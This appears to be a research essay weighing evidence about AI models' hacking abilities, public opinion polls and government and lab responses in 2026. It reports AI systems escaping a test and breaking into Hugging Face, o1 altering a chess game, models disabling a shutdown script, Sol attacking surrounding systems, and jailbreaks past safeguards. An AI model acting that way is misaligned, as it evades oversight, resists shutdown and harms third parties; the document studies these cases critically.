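Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between no successes in eight runs and three in three (p ≈ 0.006). Vidoc Security had the model divide the file into chunks and then sent a separate agent to examine each one, which probably explains much of the gap. The two companies also scored answers differently.

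So Opus 4.6 could find the subtlest showcase flaw with a good harness, as long as someone chose the file. Vidoc Security spent up to $30 per file, so checking 1,000 files would cost up to $30,000, close to what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. But Vidoc Security didn't run that search, so we don't know how many false reports it would have had to sort through.

AISLE more directly answered the objection that the models had been shown the code. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that feeds every file in a project to a cheap model and has the model review its own findings. In tests on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, most models found it in at least two of three runs, and there was only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files. The scan produced hundreds of possible flaws, and people and coding assistants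 examined the top 30 to 40. Several were real, including one that was about 26 years old. Model use for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws in important software, but weaker evidence that they would have found the ones Anthropic found. Detecting the FreeBSD flaw in the file that contains it doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked among the top 40 reports from the whole kernel, and Fort doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. AISLE didn't test whether any of the models could write a working exploit.

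### curl and Firefox

The other main evidence sceptics cited came from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for the project. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. curl's security team judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

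Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better than those tools and concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing". He stressed that this was only one codebase.

The scan measured what Mythos Preview could add after the other tools had finished. We'd expect a small result if the model was no better than those tools, but also if it was much better and there was little left to find. Stenberg received further reports of suspected problems while writing the post. If some of those turn out to be real vulnerabilities, the second explanation becomes less convincing. Some people called curl unusually well checked, and Stenberg (2026) replied in a later post, *The pressure*, that this was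 the result of decades of work, not an accident. That's a fair defence of curl, but it doesn't make the scan a better test of the model.

Firefox gave the opposite result. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. A high rating means that an ordinary visit to a web page could trigger the bug, but not that anyone has a working attack, because attackers usually need to combine several flaws to get through the browser's defences and Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check.

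Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Its breakdown suggests that Mythos Preview found about 308 of them, counting fixes in other releases. The remaining 115 or so came from other models, older methods and outside reports. That is still about four to six times the monthly total in 2025, so the new model was not the only cause of the increase. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved harness.

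Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6. The earlier search found 22 in a two-week project, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. The later search used a more developed harness and probably far more computing power.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Carlini and colleagues mention sending Mozilla 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, all of them real. If 112 is the right number to compare with 271, the increase is about 2.4-fold. But Opus 4.6 searched Firefox first, so it had the chance to find the easier bugs.

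### The scores against GPT-5.5

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that it was already public and had not caused a catastrophe. Much of the apparent similarity came from nearly saturated tests and from scores for the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that most of these tests measured breaking into networks, solving puzzles or reproducing known bugs, rather than the abilities Anthropic had called new. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 fully exploited only one or two flaws, and by much less on ExploitGym. XBOW, a security company with access to both models, also found Mythos Preview clearly better when working from source code alone. But XBOW considered GPT-5.5 the better choice for most purposes because it was much cheaper.

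Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI put the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is well above zero, so "hype" is a poor description of its exploit-writing. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the two models' intervals overlap. A jump of 3 months would be modest, while one of 13 months would be enormous.

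Epoch AI was less sure about discovery, for which it had no good benchmark. AISLE's results and the curl scan suggested that older models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. A model that can write exploits can test whether a suspected flaw is real. This could make a large practical difference, because people spend so much time checking reports.

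### More recorded vulnerabilities

Epoch AI also counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The number of flaws an organisation finds depends on how hard it searches and how many flaws each search finds. An organisation that searched much harder with last year's tools could see the same rise. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, enough for 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one, and OpenAI had a similar programme. So the rise is strong evidence that more flaws were being found, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would have found them with the same money.

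Anthropic's totals have this problem too. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

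Anthropic projected from this that the search had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. That assumes the unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones. Carlini and colleagues had said they sent the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the rest may well be less serious.

Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found this suspicious and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. The low number of patches is poor evidence for this claim, because many maintainers were overloaded and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

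### The test that would have settled it

Each piece of evidence answered a narrower question than the one people were arguing about:

| Evidence | Question it answered | Question it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit | Can the model find a flaw and attack it without help? | How often does it succeed? |
| AISLE's first test | Can small models recognise a flaw in the right function? | Would they find that function? |
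| The curl scan | What does the model add to code that other AI tools have searched? | What would it find in ordinary code? |
| Firefox and the 21 organisations | Are defenders finding more flaws? | Is that due to the model, the harness or the money? |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Which model is better at exploiting known flaws? | Which is better at finding new ones? |

To decide between the rival views on discovery, testers would have to give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code, harness and budget. They would need several projects that neither model had searched, and experts who checked the reports without knowing which model wrote them. If Opus 4.6 found nearly as many real flaws as Mythos Preview, the sceptics would be right that the extra spending explained most of the rise. Anthropic would be right if Opus 4.6 found a third as many, or reported them among a large number of false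 alarms.

Few people could have run this test in April. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could only test the other models. Mozilla had both access and a harness that could switch between models.

Anthropic's test on open-source projects came closest, because each model had one run at every entry point. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps of the scale, roughly two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the counts for the two steps overlap. But Fort guessed that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. If that is right and the runs were equally long, five runs of Opus 4.6 would cost as much as one of Mythos Preview. Since repeated runs often find the same bugs again, we can't tell which model would find more bugs for the same money.

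For exploits, the price makes little difference. If Opus 4.6 had made five times as many attempts on the Firefox flaws and succeeded at the same rate, it would have had about 10 successes, compared with 181 for Mythos Preview.

### What later months showed

About five months into Project Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public record of the findings. The total had reached 26,153, including some from other Claude models. Only 2,736 were in the public record, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes.

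Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of checked findings were real. They justify some doubt, but most of the findings in the record were still unresolved, and withdrawing a report may be quicker than fixing a flaw.

The record is stronger evidence about severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Agreement was lower in the larger samples, which weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that the model was especially good at judging severity.

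Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three published vulnerabilities in one FreeBSD release cycle, and that AISLE led Anthropic by five to one in an OpenSSL release. These numbers are small and come from a competitor, and AISLE had been working on OpenSSL since 2025. They still make it hard to argue that only Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in well-tested software.

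In August, a benchmark for finding flaws finally included a Mythos model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one kind of web flaw, in which a site lets users reach other people's records by changing an identifier. The test code contained 144 real examples. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 for the share of flaws it found (20, or 13.9%) and 5th for the share of its reports that were correct (80%). Claude Opus 4.7 had the same share of correct reports and found 23.5% of the flaws.

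This result is evidence that Mythos was not better at finding every kind of flaw, but it has little bearing on the memory errors in Anthropic's showcase. Semgrep could run Mythos only in Anthropic's security harness, which searched for many kinds of flaws at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method from the other models. The share of flaws another model found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, so the harness alone could explain Mythos's low score.

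The jump in exploit-writing has held up much better. By September, GPT-6 Astra had fully exploited all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so Mythos Preview's jump now looks more like the start of faster progress than an isolated one.

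## How demonstrations and scores affect public opinion

Most people who heard about Mythos Preview probably heard that an AI had found a 27-year-old flaw, or saw a number in a headline, but never read about harnesses or false alarms. Demonstrations are roughly stories and benchmark scores are roughly statistics, and communication researchers have spent decades testing which of the two changes more minds.

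### Stories and statistics in experiments

In a typical experiment, researchers write two versions of a message, one supporting its conclusion with a story about one person and the other with a figure for many people. They then measure how much readers agree with the conclusion. Allen and Preiss pooled 16 such comparisons, with 1,836 participants, in a 1997 meta-analysis. Statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of r = 0.074 according to *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000). If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read the statistic would be more persuaded about 54% of the time.

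Allen and colleagues also tested four versions of 15 messages on 1,270 students. Average agreement was 17.91 with a story and a statistic together, 17.58 with the statistic alone, 17.32 with the story alone and 17.22 with no evidence. Individual students typically differed from these averages by about 5 points, so even the largest gap, 0.69 points, was small. The gap between the statistic alone and the story alone could easily be due to chance.

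A later meta-analysis of 50 studies found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics (r = 0.016). But an average can hide differences that depend on the outcome measured and the topic of the message. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that in health messages, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that stories persuaded more when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health issue or a danger to themselves. Statistics persuaded more when engagement was low.

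*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade people more than statistics do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about environmental topics increased people's sense of risk, and that video strengthened this effect. The effect of video could matter for hacking demonstrations, which are easy to present as screen recordings.

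The effect of stories on beliefs also fades more slowly than that of statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people either a summary of a product's reviews or one reviewer's account, and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. The statistics had more effect at first, but that effect shrank by 73% within a day, while the effect of the stories shrank by 32%. At those rates, a story with 40% of a statistic's initial effect would have about the same effect as the statistic a day later.

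It's hard to say how much of this carries over to AI hacking. Cyberattacks fit only some of Freling and colleagues' conditions. They can be a severe threat, but they aren't a health issue, and many people think of them as something that happens to companies. The statistics in these experiments are also easier to understand than benchmark scores. Allen and colleagues, for example, used the statistic that half of students who used crack dropped out of school. A reader who learns that a model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym can't tell from the score whether to be worried.

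Another, more basic difference is that most of these messages concern how common something is, and a story is poor evidence of that. A hacking demonstration is evidence of what is possible, so someone who finds it persuasive is mistaken only if they conclude that the system usually succeeds.

Printing a success rate next to the demonstration may not prevent that mistake. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, people who read statistics about vitamin B-12 injections along with one negative story tended to discount the statistics. Adding a positive story did not have this effect. If people react to a frightening hack as they do to a bad medical experience, they may remember the hack and ignore the success rate.

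### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either a hacking demonstration or a benchmark score and compared how their beliefs changed. The existing experiments on AI test other things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures attitudes before and after people read a briefing on AI risks, but the briefings differ in whether they describe AI in human terms, not in the kind of evidence they present. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measures what an audience at Harvard thought about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity.

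The research firm Engagious came closest to testing how a hacking story affects public opinion. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that reacted to a script arguing for AI safety rules. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue that people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified.

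That is suggestive, but the two rounds differed in other ways. Engagious also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. It doesn't describe assigning people to the scripts at random, so some of the change may be due to differences between the participants. The story was also about a real break-in with a real victim, and a success in a laboratory might have persuaded fewer people.

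The result does fit a much larger experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, in which researchers gave over 10,000 people different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophes raised concern, but people worried more about present dangers. A real break-in may persuade people partly because it turns hacking by AI from a future danger into a present one.

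There is one good field experiment on officials, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and a comparison group only background on the think tank. According to The Living Library, one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

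Engagement in this experiment meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the results show what gets an office's attention but not whether a legislator's mind changed. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could even reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

### What reached the headlines

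When two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, Engadget reported in its headline that GPT-6.2 Astra had cracked the test "in five hours". That was the fastest of 12 runs, and it cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

The fastest time is a poor summary because it depends on the number of runs. If AISI had made 100 runs, the fastest time would probably have been shorter, even with the same model. Engadget's article does give the typical time and cost near the top, and it mentions that the test versions lacked the public models' safeguards.

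Two more important caveats are missing. No people or AI systems defended the network, and the models began on a machine already connected to it. Engadget wrote that the model "broke in on the first try", which suggests an attack from outside. The lack of defenders also affects what the five hours mean, because a company that doesn't monitor its network would lose it in either the fastest run or a typical one, but a good security team would have three times as long to notice the typical run.

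Stories about real incidents also lose detail. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* fairly summarizes the Hugging Face break-in in one sentence, saying that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company without either company knowing at first. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes the worry that AI is "escaping testing and wreaking havoc" without specifying the damage.

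One of the most widely reported hacking stories of 2025 was about chess. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the AI vs. Humans contest, had OpenAI's o1 play a strong chess program. Instead of just playing, the model tried to change the position of the pieces or disable its opponent. *Time* ran an exclusive on the experiment. The BBC, CNN, Fox News and others covered Palisade Research's other widely reported result, that some models disabled a script meant to shut them down.

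Its CTF results are much better evidence of hacking ability than its chess result, but its summary of the year lists no press coverage for them. The specialist site The Decoder did cover one contest. The chess result probably got more coverage largely because readers can understand cheating at chess without knowing anything about security.

### Polls before and after April 2026

Americans were worried about AI and hacking well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults polled in summer 2025 were at least somewhat concerned, including 32% who were extremely concerned and 26% who were very concerned. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the US with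 AI within 20 years. In February 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026).

A month after the announcement, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters how concerned they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to seriously harm Americans. About 43% were very concerned and 40% were somewhat concerned.

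The polls behind that 83% and Verasight's 85% asked different questions of different people, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether Mythos Preview changed public opinion. Also, when 85% of people are already concerned, that share can't rise much however alarming the news is, much like scores on a saturated benchmark. The share who are extremely concerned has more room to rise, but ARI didn't offer that answer.

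Polls that repeat a question are more useful, though the available ones are about AI in general. Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans on AI in March, about a year after an earlier poll. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55%. Chance alone would very rarely produce an 11-point rise in samples of this size.

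But all of that rise came before Mythos Preview. If Quinnipiac had polled in January and May and found an increase of a few points, people would have been tempted to credit the announcement with what may just have been the existing trend. Hacking may not have been the main cause of that trend either. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. CFG, a European think tank, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

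The next widely reported change came in September, when 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since March, according to The Straits Times. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, the margin of error on the 3-point rise is nearly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed.

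Even if opinion did shift, the Hugging Face break-in was only one possible cause. That September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the risk of extinction, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The midterm elections were also approaching, and data centres were an issue in them. Most people in Engagious' focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in until Engagious told them about it. This is some reason to doubt that the break-in had much effect on national polls by late August, although a focus group isn't a national sample.

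Pollsters can attribute a change in public opinion to one event only if they ask the same question just before and just after it, and can estimate how opinion would have changed without it. Comparing people who had heard of the event with people who hadn't doesn't provide a reliable estimate, because those who follow AI news probably had different opinions already.

### Demonstrations made to persuade

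Palisade Research runs experiments and briefs members of Congress to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. One of its staff has said publicly that it looks for things that current models can do, that correspond to a step in its argument about AI risk, and that non-experts will find clear and emotionally powerful without being misled. The staff member denied that Palisade simply looks for results that seem scary, and said it would publish a result that weakened its case if the result was interesting.

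The reasoning behind demonstrations is that people distrust thought experiments but take notice of something an AI system actually did. In briefings, Palisade Research asks the audience how they would crack a simple cipher, then shows them a model working through it. People who had insisted that AI can't really think tend to drop the objection. An earlier version used a graduate-level maths problem and had much less effect, because nobody could follow it.

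Critics object that when an organisation looks for results that support its conclusion, the collection can mislead even if each result is true, as it would if a tobacco company funded only the experiments likely to make cigarettes look safe. They also point out that many of these results could hardly have changed the organisation's mind. The staff member accepted much of this, saying that if models could not copy themselves in 2026, it would not change Palisade Research's views much, because the organisation expects them to manage it eventually.

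Critics of the chess experiment also objected specifically to its prompt, which told the model to "win against a powerful chess engine" and gave it general access to the computer. They argued that a model taking this literally might reasonably conclude that altering the game is allowed. Defenders replied that the researchers had been open about telling the models to win, and that users routinely give AI agents loosely worded instructions.

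The shutdown experiment led to a similar dispute. Two outside researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found that the behaviour disappeared when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else. Palisade Research replied that, with the same wording, it did not disappear in every model it had tested. Both agreed that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, not to survive. Many people would assume something more alarming from a headline about an AI refusing to be switched off.

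I think the critics are right about how to read a collection of such demonstrations, but each one is still good evidence that a behaviour is possible. It is very weak evidence of how often the behaviour happens under ordinary instructions, because the organisation was looking for conditions that would produce it. Palisade Research similarly concedes that it learns less from existence proofs than it would like about when and why models behave as they do.

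Some defenders of this work suggested that organisations should state their aims in their papers and encourage groups without political goals to study the same questions. Publishing failed and exploratory runs also helps, and Palisade Research says it has done this for nearly all its shutdown experiments. Along with dramatic examples, Palisade shows policymakers METR's trend lines for the length of task that AI can complete, and says many officials hadn't seen them before.

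### Scores that reassure

Critics of scary demonstrations mostly worry that people will become too alarmed. A low benchmark score can make people too complacent, and they have less reason to question it because nobody seems to be trying to frighten them.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If AISI had tested only Sol, journalists could truthfully have written the headline "AI fails Britain's hardest hacking test", and readers might have concluded that hardened networks were safe for now. News reports rarely have room for the partial results that might correct this impression.

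Percentages can also make a serious ability seem weak. For example, Mythos Preview scored 17% on ExploitGym by exploiting 157 real flaws. "AI fails 83% of hacking tasks" and "AI writes 157 working exploits" would both be accurate headlines for this result, but a reader who saw only the first could easily think there was little to worry about.

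## How governments and AI companies have acted on each kind of evidence

A misleading headline may worry or reassure people for a day. A company or government that misreads the same evidence may release a dangerous model or withdraw a useful one. Five decisions in 2026 left enough of a public record to compare the evidence behind them:

| Decision | Demonstrations cited | Scores cited |
|---|---|---|
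| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Thousands of zero-days, with three cases described individually | CyberGym and several coding benchmarks |
| The US government orders a classified hacking benchmark (June) | None | None |
| The US government suspends access to two Anthropic models (June) | One reported way around a model's safeguards | None |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical (September) | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | ExploitBench and a set of newer V8 flaws |
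| The UK's NCSC urges organisations to revisit their risk assessments (December) | Two models finding their own route through Zero Energy | Success in every completed run |

### Anthropic's restricted release

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's announcement began with the zero-days, then described the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg and an attack on Linux. It gave the CyberGym score afterwards, as further evidence of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

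The CyberGym score alone could hardly have justified the decision. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly, scored almost as well. The demonstrations were better grounds for caution because they showed the model doing what Anthropic feared attackers would use it to do.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview also depended on a forecast of how soon others would build a similar model. Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if they can fix enough software before then. Anthropic expected others to catch up soon, but it could not determine the timing from demonstrations of what Mythos Preview could do.

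Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants on 2 June. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but has stronger safeguards. Anthropic ended the public's nine-week wait for a model of this class because it trusted its new safeguards, although the evidence of danger was as strong as before.

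### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra rating

OpenAI decided in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

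A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, but it published no scores. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

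"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof, but it makes sense for the precautions OpenAI took, because a false alarm would mostly have meant lost time. OpenAI isolated its test environments, monitored Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security rules.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating. It cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench but worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it also cited the test on the 20 newer V8 flaws. While working on these known flaws, Astra found two previously unknown ones (zero-days) and used them in an attack, so the test also produced a demonstration. The attacks on the browser and operating system came from the hands-on tests.

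Neither kind of evidence quite matches the wording of the first condition. ExploitBench covers known flaws in one part of one browser, so even a score of 100% can't satisfy a condition about unknown flaws in many systems. The hands-on tests involved unknown flaws in hardened software, but OpenAI described only two targets, so someone had to judge whether success on these meant that Astra could break into "many". The experts also had to ask Astra to adapt its browser attack to the official release, which is arguably human intervention, though minor.

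A benchmark like FrontierCyber, which uses many current products, comes closer. But the framework sets no pass mark, so OpenAI would still have to decide what success rate counts as "many" and which products count as "critical". OpenAI said its evidence "all together" had led to the rating.

This leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and outsiders can't check how the company used it. The rating is more believable because it led to delays and extra safeguards, although calling a model the first of its kind is also good advertising. AISI's Zero Energy result, published three months later, independently supports the rating to some extent under the second condition, but that network was simulated and undefended.

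OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical rating, after concluding that its safeguards were good enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, which was its most drastic step that summer. It then built a test that gave models a similar chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

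### A suspension based on one demonstration

The US government acted on much less evidence on 12 June, when it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

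Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

If that is right, the demonstration showed a gap in the safeguards but not that attackers gained anything from it. To find that out, the government needed a comparison with other models. Anthropic and its partners made one within about two weeks, and the government could have asked for one before it acted.

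This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended. The government lifted the order on 30 June, but not necessarily because it accepted Anthropic's view of the evidence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique over 99% of the time and promised the government more access to future models before release.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work.

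### The classified benchmark

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order mentions "new national security considerations" but names no model, incident or test result. The Brennan Center says the release of Mythos partly motivated the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic's chief executive had met the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

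The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. They also had to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licensing system. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. It directed officials to help operators such as community banks get better security tools.

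The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and that the programme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

The deadline was 1 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

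Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his statement didn't establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes its tasks less likely to end up in a model's training data and lets the government include serious software vulnerabilities that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders found the weak elicitation in CyberSecEval 2 and the broken tasks in NYU CTF Bench because they could examine both benchmarks. If the NSA's harness is poor or its tasks are faulty, few people will be able to notice.

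Developers may not learn the result either, since the order requires the government to share assessments only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objecting to a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He argues that access is voluntary but a developer can't opt out of the label.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Their review would take extra time but could catch errors without making the tasks public.

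The US government may be publishing fewer scores. In May, CAISI announced agreements under which developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed for testing. By June, the press was reporting that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator asked two White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. The senator argued that published results help other researchers and had revealed security weaknesses in Chinese models.

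### Official advice to defenders

Other official reactions were less drastic and depended less on exactly how capable the models were. After the Mythos Preview announcement, the UK government wrote an open letter to business leaders. It urged them to plan for a rapid increase in such models over the next year and to take basic security seriously, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*.

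NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* attributed the claims about zero-days and exploits to Anthropic. It recommended that organisations review their existing defences, which would be good advice even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

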